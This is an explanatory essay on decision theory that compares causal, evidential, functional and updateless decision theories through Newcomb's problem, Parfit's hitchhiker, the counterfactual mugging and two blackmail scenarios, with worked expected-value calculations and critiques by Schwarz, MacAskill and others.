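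Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it will not perform the act, this is 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares note that if Eve, who follows EDT, starts out certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she will take both whatever she knows about the predictor, because she cannot evaluate taking only one.

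If an agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, the conditional probabilities are well defined, but the resulting decision may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably damaged and will do badly, so it goes left. If that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is flawed, because the right-hand path may be good.

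The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. But it would learn what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so the applicant profits from the experiment. The applicant would not get the job if it were consistently disposed to steal.

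People manage to take the $10. Someone who is sure of taking it may have an absurd idea of what would be true if they took the $5 instead ("I'd have to be blind!"), but they still see that taking the $5 would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands.

### Schwarz's objections

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to define FDT with an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities as though that sentence were true, but they concede that it is not clear how to define one. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and describe the task of discovering what depends on a function's output as "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that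 without such an account, nobody can say what FDT recommends even in the examples Yudkowsky and Soares favour, so they have offered a "promissory note".

Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that anyone can redeem it. He observes that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in order to reach a contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, however absurd. If Fiona supposes in this way that FDT recommends two-boxing, it follows that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because of the same flaw, and switching from the "if" of logic to the "would" of ordinary English does not remove it.

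If Fiona somehow avoids drawing these conclusions, Schwarz argues, her revised degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that her function outputs "one-box". A coherent agent who is certain of something is also certain of what it entails, so "one-box" should have probability 1. But "two-box" also has probability 1, because she is supposing it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, covers FDT as well as CDT. Joyce's theorem requires suppositions to leave probabilities coherent, so Schwarz's argument casts doubt on this claim.

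Schwarz also asks what to hold fixed when supposing that the function had answered differently. Supposing that a match was struck at noon changes one event at one time, but "FDT outputs two-box on this input" doesn't describe an event at a particular place or time. Fiona might face Newcomb's problem today and play a prisoner's dilemma against her twin tomorrow. When she supposes that her function two-boxes today, should she also suppose that it defects tomorrow? If so, she may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. If not, she needs a reason for changing one output of the function without changing the other.

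MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by trying to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. That world would need different mathematics, hence different laws of nature, and would presumably contain no atoms and nothing of value, yet Fiona is supposed to imagine an ordinary room with an empty box in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent that asks what would happen if it made its decisions with some other function. This agent must still suppose something impossible. The predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts that function predicts as if it behaved like the other one.

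Schwarz suggests that Fiona suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes. This is possible, since some agents do. The proposal works well for a predictor who has examined Fiona, because the predictor would have seen something different if she had been different. It is less clear that it works for her twin, who might have stayed exactly the same if Fiona had been different, unless Fiona also holds fixed that they are alike. So the proposal removes the contradiction but leaves open what Fiona should hold fixed.

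### Mathematicians and graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. When they wrote, nobody had proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Mathematicians could still discuss what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation was probably a contradiction. Fiona's task may also be easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only has to work out how a prediction of her choice would differ if she chose differently, and people are reasonably good at that.

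The reply shows that one can reason sensibly about an impossible claim before knowing it is impossible. It helps less with a claim that one already believes to be false, and Fiona is almost certain that she will one-box. A mathematician in that position goes back to deriving contradictions, as Schwarz describes. Demski and Garrabrant, who are sympathetic to FDT, say that dropping the assumption that agents know every logical truth does not remove the problem.

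The other reply is to treat the answer as an input. CDT does not tell Carl what causes what, so he starts with a causal graph. Likewise, FDT can start with a graph that shows what depends on the function's output. Fiona then follows the graph's arrows instead of deriving consequences from arithmetic, so she doesn't run into contradictions. The graph also determines what she holds fixed. Her probabilities remain coherent as long as she treats the function's output as an ordinary unknown quantity and not as a consequence of the axioms.

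But this approach needs a graph that shows more than causal dependence. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for the other kinds. Soares and Fallenstein list some of the obstacles. An opponent may run the agent's algorithm in a foreign programming language or in a disguised form. Another may copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so the graph needs a separate source of randomness. CDT has a milder version of this problem, because a detailed enough description of a computer contains transistors but no single object labelled "the act".

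MacAskill doubts that there is a correct graph to find. He thinks a predictor's simulation is as open to interpretation as his foreign calculator with the reversed minus signs, so Fiona should one-box if the simulation's symbols are read as running her algorithm and two-box if they are read another way, on which it doesn't run it.

A defender can answer this example by connecting both displays to the same node in the graph, since each is the negative of the other even if the calculators compute different functions. But MacAskill expects the problem to recur for any account of dependence, because on most accounts of computation a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the structure of Fiona's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and her choice between the boxes would depend on the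 economic effects. Ruling out such matches requires a theory of which interpretations count, and drawing the graph already assumes one.

### Two attempts to do without the supposition

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids counterpossibles by keeping the agent uncertain about itself. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not part of the environments it considers, whereas the new agent considers whole universes that each include a description of the agent. It also predicts its own actions along with its observations. To evaluate an action, it adds that action to its evidence, discards any universe in which it would have acted otherwise, and calculates the expected reward in those that remain. As a result,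 it behaves as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy of itself expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the copy is inexact and the agent thinks it will match its choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*, so the agent cooperates whenever *s* is above 75%. The agent doesn't have to be told to look for similarities, because a universe containing two copies of one complicated program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated ones, and so starts with a higher probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior based on simplicity always links the agent's own policy to its environment in this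 way.

They give up FDT's distinction between a predictor and a lesion. Their rule is a form of EDT, so the agent will abstain from smoking if smoking is still evidence of the lesion given everything else the agent has observed. They set FDT aside because they consider it hard to formalise in their framework and far from how current AI models make predictions.

They also have to assume a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent gives every possible history and action some probability above zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. It prevents division by zero, but does not by itself prevent the cosmic-ray mistake. If an agent took the $10 only in the random universe, it would expect random events after taking the $10, and might prefer the $5. Considering every computable universe makes this less likely, since in many of them the agent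 takes the $10 and is paid. But the proof that the agent's predictions become accurate applies to the actions it takes, not to those it always avoids. To say whether an agent's behaviour is actually best, and not just best according to its own beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues again need an assumption about what the others would have done if it had behaved differently.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, separates uncertainty to which an agent can assign probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning them. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. A hypothesis may specify how the world responds to the policy itself. The agent then compares the policies' scores without considering what would follow if its own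 program broke the laws of logic.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing, and a predictor of accuracy α read that policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is ten times that probability, plus 1 − *p* for the times the agent also takes the transparent box. This reward rises with *p* exactly when α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent followed the best policy, one-boxing above that accuracy and two-boxing below it.

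This result is weaker than it may seem. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and with no Knightian uncertainty left, the worst-case rule made no difference. The agent one-boxes because it was given a model in which the prediction depends on its policy, just as Fiona one-boxes because she was given a graph with an arrow from her function to the prediction.

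When the worst-case rule makes a difference, it lowers the agent's reward in worlds that turn out to be safe. In another experiment, agents chose between two gambles, and in "risky" worlds the one that usually gave a higher reward occasionally brought a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly assumed that only 1% were risky. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4. So far the implementation handles only single-step decisions with a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses.

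## Parfit's hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy in advance

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent already knows what the predictor did when she chooses, unlike in Newcomb's problem. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw from a cash machine there. The driver cannot enforce payment once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

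An agent whose policy is to pay can truthfully promise to do so. The driver believes her 99% of the time and mistakenly leaves her behind 1% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent whose policy is to keep the money has to lie to get a ride. The driver catches the lie 99% of the time, so the expected cost is $990,000. Paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

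Now suppose the agent has arrived in town. Carl, who follows CDT, sees that paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so he keeps the money. If he foresees this in the desert, he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him there.

Eve, who follows EDT, does no better. In Newcomb's problem she leaves $1,000 behind because that is good evidence that the other box is full. But in town she is already certain that the driver rescued her, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. She refuses to pay, and the driver can foresee this too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the hitchhiker shows what is new in FDT more clearly than Newcomb's problem, where Eve does as well as Fiona, or the smoking lesion, where Carl matches her.

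### When both boxes are transparent

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, with two transparent boxes, has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. A full box B corresponds to the rescue, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver.

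Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives exactly the payoffs of the transparent Newcomb problem. Dying in the desert becomes $1,000, which is what an agent gets if she finds box B empty and takes box A. Being rescued and paying becomes $1,000,000, and being rescued and keeping the money becomes $1,001,000. A policy of leaving box A behind on seeing both boxes full therefore has an expected value of $990,010, and a policy of taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

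Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing misleads them, because one story emphasizes death and the other emphasizes money left in a box. They add that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. This also weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT. Someone may feel that the agent ought to pay because she promised to, and an agent who minds breaking promises would pay under any of these theories. The problem tests decision theories only if the agent cares only about her life and her money.

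Fiona, who follows FDT, takes one box even though she can see the million. Her graph has one node for what her function outputs when it receives "full" as input, and another for "empty". The prediction, which depends on the "full" node, determines what she will see and therefore which of the two nodes controls her act. When Carl and Eve see a full box, they update their probabilities and treat the box as full whatever they do. Fiona keeps her prior probabilities and intervenes on the "full" node. If she sets it to "one-box", she gets the million 99% of the time and $1,000 otherwise. If she sets it to "two-box", she gets $1,001,000 only when the predictor makes a mistake. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box.

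Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one box here leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still thinks taking both is rational, because someone facing two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent inclined to take both will find box B empty 99 times out of 100: "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." But their reply is about how rarely such an agent sees a full box, and Schwarz is asking what she should do when she sees one.

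In some versions of these problems, the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take one box, but her prediction doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then make every prediction wrong by taking one box if B is empty and both if it is full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend making the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of the act. Drescher's predictor does this by predicting how the agent would respond to one particular observation.

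### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing in return, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has already had the ride. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game, so you could not have committed to paying in advance, and you will not meet Omega again.

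Under the prior, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Paying remains the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so Carl and Eve both refuse.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, nearly everyone who would pay the driver gets home alive, so their policy benefits them in the world they actually live in. In the counterfactual mugging, however, everyone who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer, because the $10,000 goes only to people whose coin landed heads, and Omega never asks them to pay.

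A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has two left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people thought you would owe him $100, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But repaying Bob also preserves a friendship and encourages him to do such favours again. Bob would also presumably have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. So the intuition that you should repay Bob does not straightforwardly apply to Omega.

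### Updateless decision theory

Carl and Eve would both have liked to commit to paying, if they had been given the chance early enough. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent that could commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes. People who set an alarm in the evening and switch it off in the morning are also inconsistent in this way, but the cause is how they discount the future, whereas for Carl and Eve it is updating.

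UDT removes the inconsistency because the agent keeps evaluating its options from the prior. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is another program that runs the agent's program and may also contain predictors that examine the agent's program. The agent compares outputs by working out how the world program would run if its own program returned each one.

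McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states two versions of the theory formally. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

UDT1: on input *x*, return the output *y* that maximises Σ M(*x*, *y*, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: find the policy *f* that maximises Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), and on input *x* return *f*(*x*)

E ranges over the possible histories of the world, and U(E) is the utility of a history. M is the probability that the history occurs if the agent's program returns *y* on input *x* or, in UDT1.1, if it follows the policy *f*. Dai does not specify how the agent should arrive at these probabilities and calls the missing component a "mathematical intuition". It must serve the same purpose as Fiona's graph, so UDT also faces the problem of counterpossibles.

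Suppose the agent in the mugging starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends up with $100 either way. It therefore pays, and hearing that the coin landed tails does not change the calculation.

A UDT agent still uses evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the balls that remain, which is also what an updating agent would say. UDT and updating lead to different choices when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

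Dai later found that copies of a UDT1 agent can fail to coordinate with each other. Suppose two copies receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. They win $20 between them if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copy that receives 1 considers what would happen if its program answered A to the input 1. The result depends on how the program answers the input 2, which the agent hasn't determined. The same is true of answering B, so the two options look equally good. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, they both answer A and win nothing.

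A UDT1.1 agent compares all four policies: answering A to both numbers, B to both, A to 1 and B to 2, or B to 1 and A to 2. The last two win the $20. Both copies perform the same calculation, so if the agent's tie-breaking rule selects "A to 1 and B to 2", both will choose that policy. Each then looks up the answer for its own number.

UDT1 can also fail when there is no tie. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the opposite result chooses differently. A UDT1 agent that expects the simulation to choose $10 will also choose $10, while a UDT1.1 agent always takes the $20.

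The reasoning that makes an agent pay the driver can also make it carry out threats. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Once he has stolen something, revenge only adds to her losses, so the threat is not subgame perfect. Under UDT, Alice should still take revenge if people seldom steal from those who take revenge. Suppose a theft costs her $100, revenge costs her a further $300, and Bob has a 90% chance of stealing if she would let it go and a 10% chance if she would take revenge. A policy of letting thefts go then costs her $90 on average, and a policy of revenge costs her $40. An agent that refuses to give in to threats because refusal is the better policy may have an equally good reason to make threats of its own.

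### Separating dependence from updating

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ways FDT departs from CDT. An agent can link outcomes to its choice by evidence, by physical causation or by the logical dependence that FDT adds. It can also either update on what it has observed and choose an act, or choose a policy without updating. Combining these options gives six theories, including FDT and an updateful variant of it that was apparently new to the literature.

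| Theory | Link between choice and outcome | Updates first? | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Evidence | Yes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Physical causation | Yes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Logical dependence | Yes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Evidence | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
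| Updateless CDT | Physical causation | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Logical dependence | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, an agent's choice depends only on whether its theory updates on what it sees. Agents that update take both boxes, and the rest take one. Even an agent following an updateless version of CDT takes one box, because its policy existed before the prediction and physically influenced it. So Fiona's success in this problem and in Parfit's hitchhiker does not depend on the idea that a prediction depends on a mathematical function.

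In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent has nothing to observe, so it makes no difference whether a theory updates. An updateless CDT agent still defects, because physically changing one twin's policy would not change the other's. To cooperate, an agent must treat its choice either as evidence about the twin's choice or, as in FDT, as logically linked to it.

MacDermott and colleagues add that choosing a policy helps only if the agent does not first update on its observations. If it has already updated on box B being full, the policy of taking both boxes gets $1,000 more than the policy of taking one.

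FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares published it does not quite fit the last row. Under their formula, an agent chooses the function's output for the current observation, as in UDT1, whereas MacDermott and colleagues, for simplicity, treat an FDT agent as choosing a whole policy. In the game with two copies, Fiona would use the published formula to set the node for her own number and leave the other node alone, so she would face the same tie as a UDT1 agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, because it makes a difference in certain problems with several agents, though not in any that their paper discusses.

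UDT is harder to classify. *Updateless Decision Theory* says that UDT treats consequences as EDT does, which would make it an updateless form of EDT. MacDermott and colleagues place it with FDT because it seems to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem. An earlier explanation, *What Is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), gets this result by assuming that the agent chooses its own source code. The lesion then has no influence over the choice, so the correlation disappears. A commenter who otherwise liked the explanation thought this seemed like cheating.

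Updateless EDT matches FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues say that it seems to disagree with FDT only where philosophers doubt that the problem is well defined. It also needs much less information, because an agent can estimate the required probabilities by watching how similar agents fare, without a graph of logical dependence, which nobody knows how to construct. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

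### Why count a branch that is not real?

In the counterfactual mugging, the strength of the precommitment argument depends on when the agent could have committed itself. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that Carl would agree to pay if asked before Omega had studied him, because his agreement would affect what Omega found. If asked after Omega had modeled him but before he knew how the coin had landed, he would refuse, because nothing he did could change the model. Eve would agree at either time and would refuse only after learning that the coin had landed tails.

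So "act as you would have bound yourself to act" is incomplete advice until it specifies when the agent would have chosen and by which theory. UDT has the agent choose from its prior. CDT alone does not lead to this, because it recommends binding oneself only with respect to predictions that nobody has made yet. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski regards CDT as in some sense inconsistent because it recommends its own replacement in Newcomb's problem. That gives Carl a reason to change his ways before he meets Omega, but no reason, by his own standards, to hand over $100 afterwards.

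Defenders of standard decision theory can also blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule should not be faulted for leading to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. If Meacham is right, Carl's inability to sign a contract does not excuse his death in the desert. Even then, it would not follow that Carl should pay once he is in town.

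Yudkowsky and Soares aim their argument from the value of information mainly at EDT. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. With transparent boxes, Eve expects $11,000. If she could wear a blindfold and the predictor took this into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and expect $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Fiona has no use for one because she takes one box either way. Carl would not buy one after the prediction either, since he takes both boxes whether or not he can see inside them.

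The economists' principle is most plausible when nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. One of Schelling's defences against threats is to be unavailable for messages, which can help even a victim who would respond to every message rationally. Eve's information is harmful for a similar reason: the predictor has already acted on what she would do with it. Her willingness to pay for a blindfold may therefore show only that she is in an awkward strategic position. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their arguments from precommitment and information get their force from a third argument, that followers of FDT end up with more utility. They ask whether anyone would hide decision theory textbooks from their daughter for fear that she might adopt the correct theory and do worse.

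A parent can want their daughter to be an FDT agent and still deny that she should pay Omega on tails. By then she knows that she won't get the $10,000, and the $4,950 is an average over both heads and tails. A commenter on Nesov's post replies that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. That is true, but someone who has just learned that the coin landed tails may no longer want to be that sort of person.

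Another reply is that the heads branch is also real. *What Is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* traces UDT to the philosophical views that there is no objective present moment and no persisting self, that a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton, and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. On these views, somebody with as good a claim to be you as anyone else receives the $10,000. *Another Attempt to Explain UDT* (2010) likewise assumes that the decision affects a heads-universe and a tails-universe of equal weight. Nesov anticipated this reply in a postscript, where he asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in almost every parallel world, so that almost nobody receives the money. An agent who pays because other branches are real has no reason to pay in this version, but a UDT agent whose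 prior still gives heads a probability of one half pays anyway.

A symmetric variant discussed on LessWrong makes the benefit real. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Anyone who would pay in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while anyone who would refuse in both gains nothing. But Eve can pay here without considering what she would gain in a world that isn't actual. Her paying on tails is strong evidence that she would have paid on heads, because the two situations are so alike, and she receives the $10,000 in the actual world. The variant is therefore a problem for Carl, but it does not show that anyone should pay in Nesov's original case.

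*Disentangling Four Motivations for Acting in Accordance with UDT* (2023) examines why someone who was not already updateless might act as UDT recommends, when the updateless act is, roughly by definition, bad from their current perspective. The arguments from precommitment and utility give a reason to someone who has not yet met the driver or Omega, but little reason to someone who has already updated, unless she independently cares about outcomes she knows to be unreal. The same disagreement is sharper when following the policy means a certain and terrible loss, as in the Bomb case.

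An agent that evaluates policies by its prior must also count possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Another of Nesov's commenters imagines No-mega, an equally reliable predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that by your prior you will meet No-mega with probability *p*, and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Unlike an updateful agent, a UDT agent cannot ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared. Defenders reply that for every No-mega there is a conceivable opposite predictor who rewards paying, so the two roughly cancel out. Whether they do depends on the prior, and two UDT agents with different priors can choose policies that clash, as they may in a game of Chicken.

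## Two blackmail letters

An agent who refuses a blackmailer for the sake of a policy may lose far more than the $100 she would give Omega on tails, though she can also expect fewer blackmail attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories on two blackmail letters. In each case the sender predicts the agent's reply and wants $1,000, and $1,000,000 is at stake. In Mechanical Blackmail, Carl (who follows CDT) and Eve (EDT) pay, and Fiona (FDT) refuses. In XOR Blackmail, only Eve pays.

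### Mechanical Blackmail

The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

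Publication would hurt the blackmailer as much as her victim, so the victim could ignore the threat if the blackmailer still had to publish the information herself. She makes the threat credible by giving up control of the program that publishes it, like Schelling's driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop.

When Carl reads the letter, the program has already been started, and nothing he does can change that. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays. Eve has updated on the fact that the program is running, so she sees refusing only as evidence that she will lose $1,000,000, and she pays too. The blackmailer writes to them because she can predict that they will pay. Either of them would have paid up to $1,000 in advance to commit themselves to refusing.

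Fiona intervenes on the node for what her function outputs when it receives a blackmail letter. If she sets it to "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and Fiona loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program. Refusing looks better, so she refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone. If a letter did arrive, Fiona would not want to switch temporarily to CDT, because she would suppose that blackmailers send letters to agents whose function makes such switches.

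Soares defends this way of choosing in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He argues that every deliberate choice works by making some outcomes contradictory. If a program compares its options and outputs the best one, it would be a contradiction for it to output a worse one. Similarly, if Fiona refuses to pay, it would be a contradiction for her to have received a letter from a perfect predictor who writes only to people who will pay. But a real blackmailer would sometimes be wrong, so refusing would make letters rare rather than impossible. Whether refusing is worthwhile then depends on how rare they are.

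### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Let *D* be the damage the blackmailer threatens and *d* the sum she demands. Let *r* be the chance that the agent receives a threat if her policy is to refuse, and *p* the chance that she receives one if her policy is to pay. A refuser suffers the damage whenever a threat arrives, and a payer hands over the money whenever one arrives, so their expected losses are:

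Refusing: *r* × *D*

Paying: *p* × *d*

Refusing is the better policy when *r* × *D* is less than *p* × *d*, or equivalently when *r*/*p* is less than *d*/*D*. That is, the ratio of a refuser's risk of receiving a threat to a payer's risk must be smaller than the ratio of the demand to the damage.

In Mechanical Blackmail, *d*/*D* is 0.1%. If payers always receive the letter, refusing is right as long as the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from less than 0.1% of refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09% as an example. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses, even when she has the letter in her hand and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They also say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, which is evidently a slip for 0.11%, since refusing costs an average of $110 at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

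The threshold depends on the size of the demand relative to the damage. In the first version of the problem, by Soares and Fallenstein, an AI researcher threatens a stock-trading program with a computer virus that would crash the market. The program stands to lose at least $150 million and can prevent this by paying $100 million. If the loss would be exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as a refuser is less than two thirds as likely as a payer to receive the threat. If the demand were $1 and the damage $1,000,000, the threshold would be one millionth.

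Carl and Eve in effect use the same condition with *r* and *p* both equal to 1, because they have updated on the arrival of the threat. They therefore pay whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. Fiona does the same if the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of what they will do, so FDT does not recommend refusing all blackmail. In that case, her policy does not affect whether she receives a threat, so *r* equals *p*, and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

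A commenter on Schwarz's blog pointed this out in 2022, adding that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer might be someone who threatens people unconditionally. Suppose that one blackmailer in 500 threatens unconditionally, that the rest predict perfectly, and that Fiona cannot tell which kind has written to her. A policy of refusing would cost her $2,000 on average and a policy of paying would cost $1,000, so she pays all of them, which makes it profitable for the predicting blackmailers to threaten her too.

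A blackmailer can therefore also adjust her price. If her error rate is 0.09%, Fiona would refuse a demand for $1,000 but would pay $899. A perfect predictor could get nothing from her. A blackmailer may therefore profit from a reputation as a poor judge of people. She might even choose her policy of making threats before she looks at her victims, so that she and they are racing to commit first.

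She profits from this strategy only if more than 99.9% of the people she threatens pay, because each refusal costs her $1,000,000 and each payment brings in $1,000. She would lose money on average by threatening an agent who refused one letter in 500, chosen at random. Partial refusal of this kind becomes important in the ultimatum game.

### XOR Blackmail

The other letter concerns termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following is true, and he explains this in the letter:

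- the house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

("XOR" is the programmer's abbreviation for "exclusive or", which means that one of two statements is true but not both.)

Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is never wrong. If Eve learned that she had paid, she would be certain that the house had no termites, so paying has an expected loss of $1,000. If she learned that she had refused, she would be certain of an infestation, so refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000. She therefore pays, even though the house was already free of termites and her payment has no effect on that. Anyone who can predict Eve can take more money from her in the same way by finding out which of her worries are unfounded and writing to her about those.

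Carl refuses because the infestation is causally upstream of his choice, so paying can't change his chance of having termites. Fiona refuses because her function's output affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. They disagree about what would have happened had they paid. Carl thinks he would still have received the letter and still had termites, which would mean an infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona thinks the letter would never have come.

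The correspondent in the MIRI exchange suggested that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but paying is best once the letter has arrived. Soares answered that paying wastes $1,000 at either time. There are four conceivable worlds, with or without the letter and with or without termites, and the agent's policy determines which two are possible. If termites have a prior probability of 1%, the policies compare as follows.

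| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | Letter; lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter; lose $1,000,000 | No letter; lose nothing | $10,000 |

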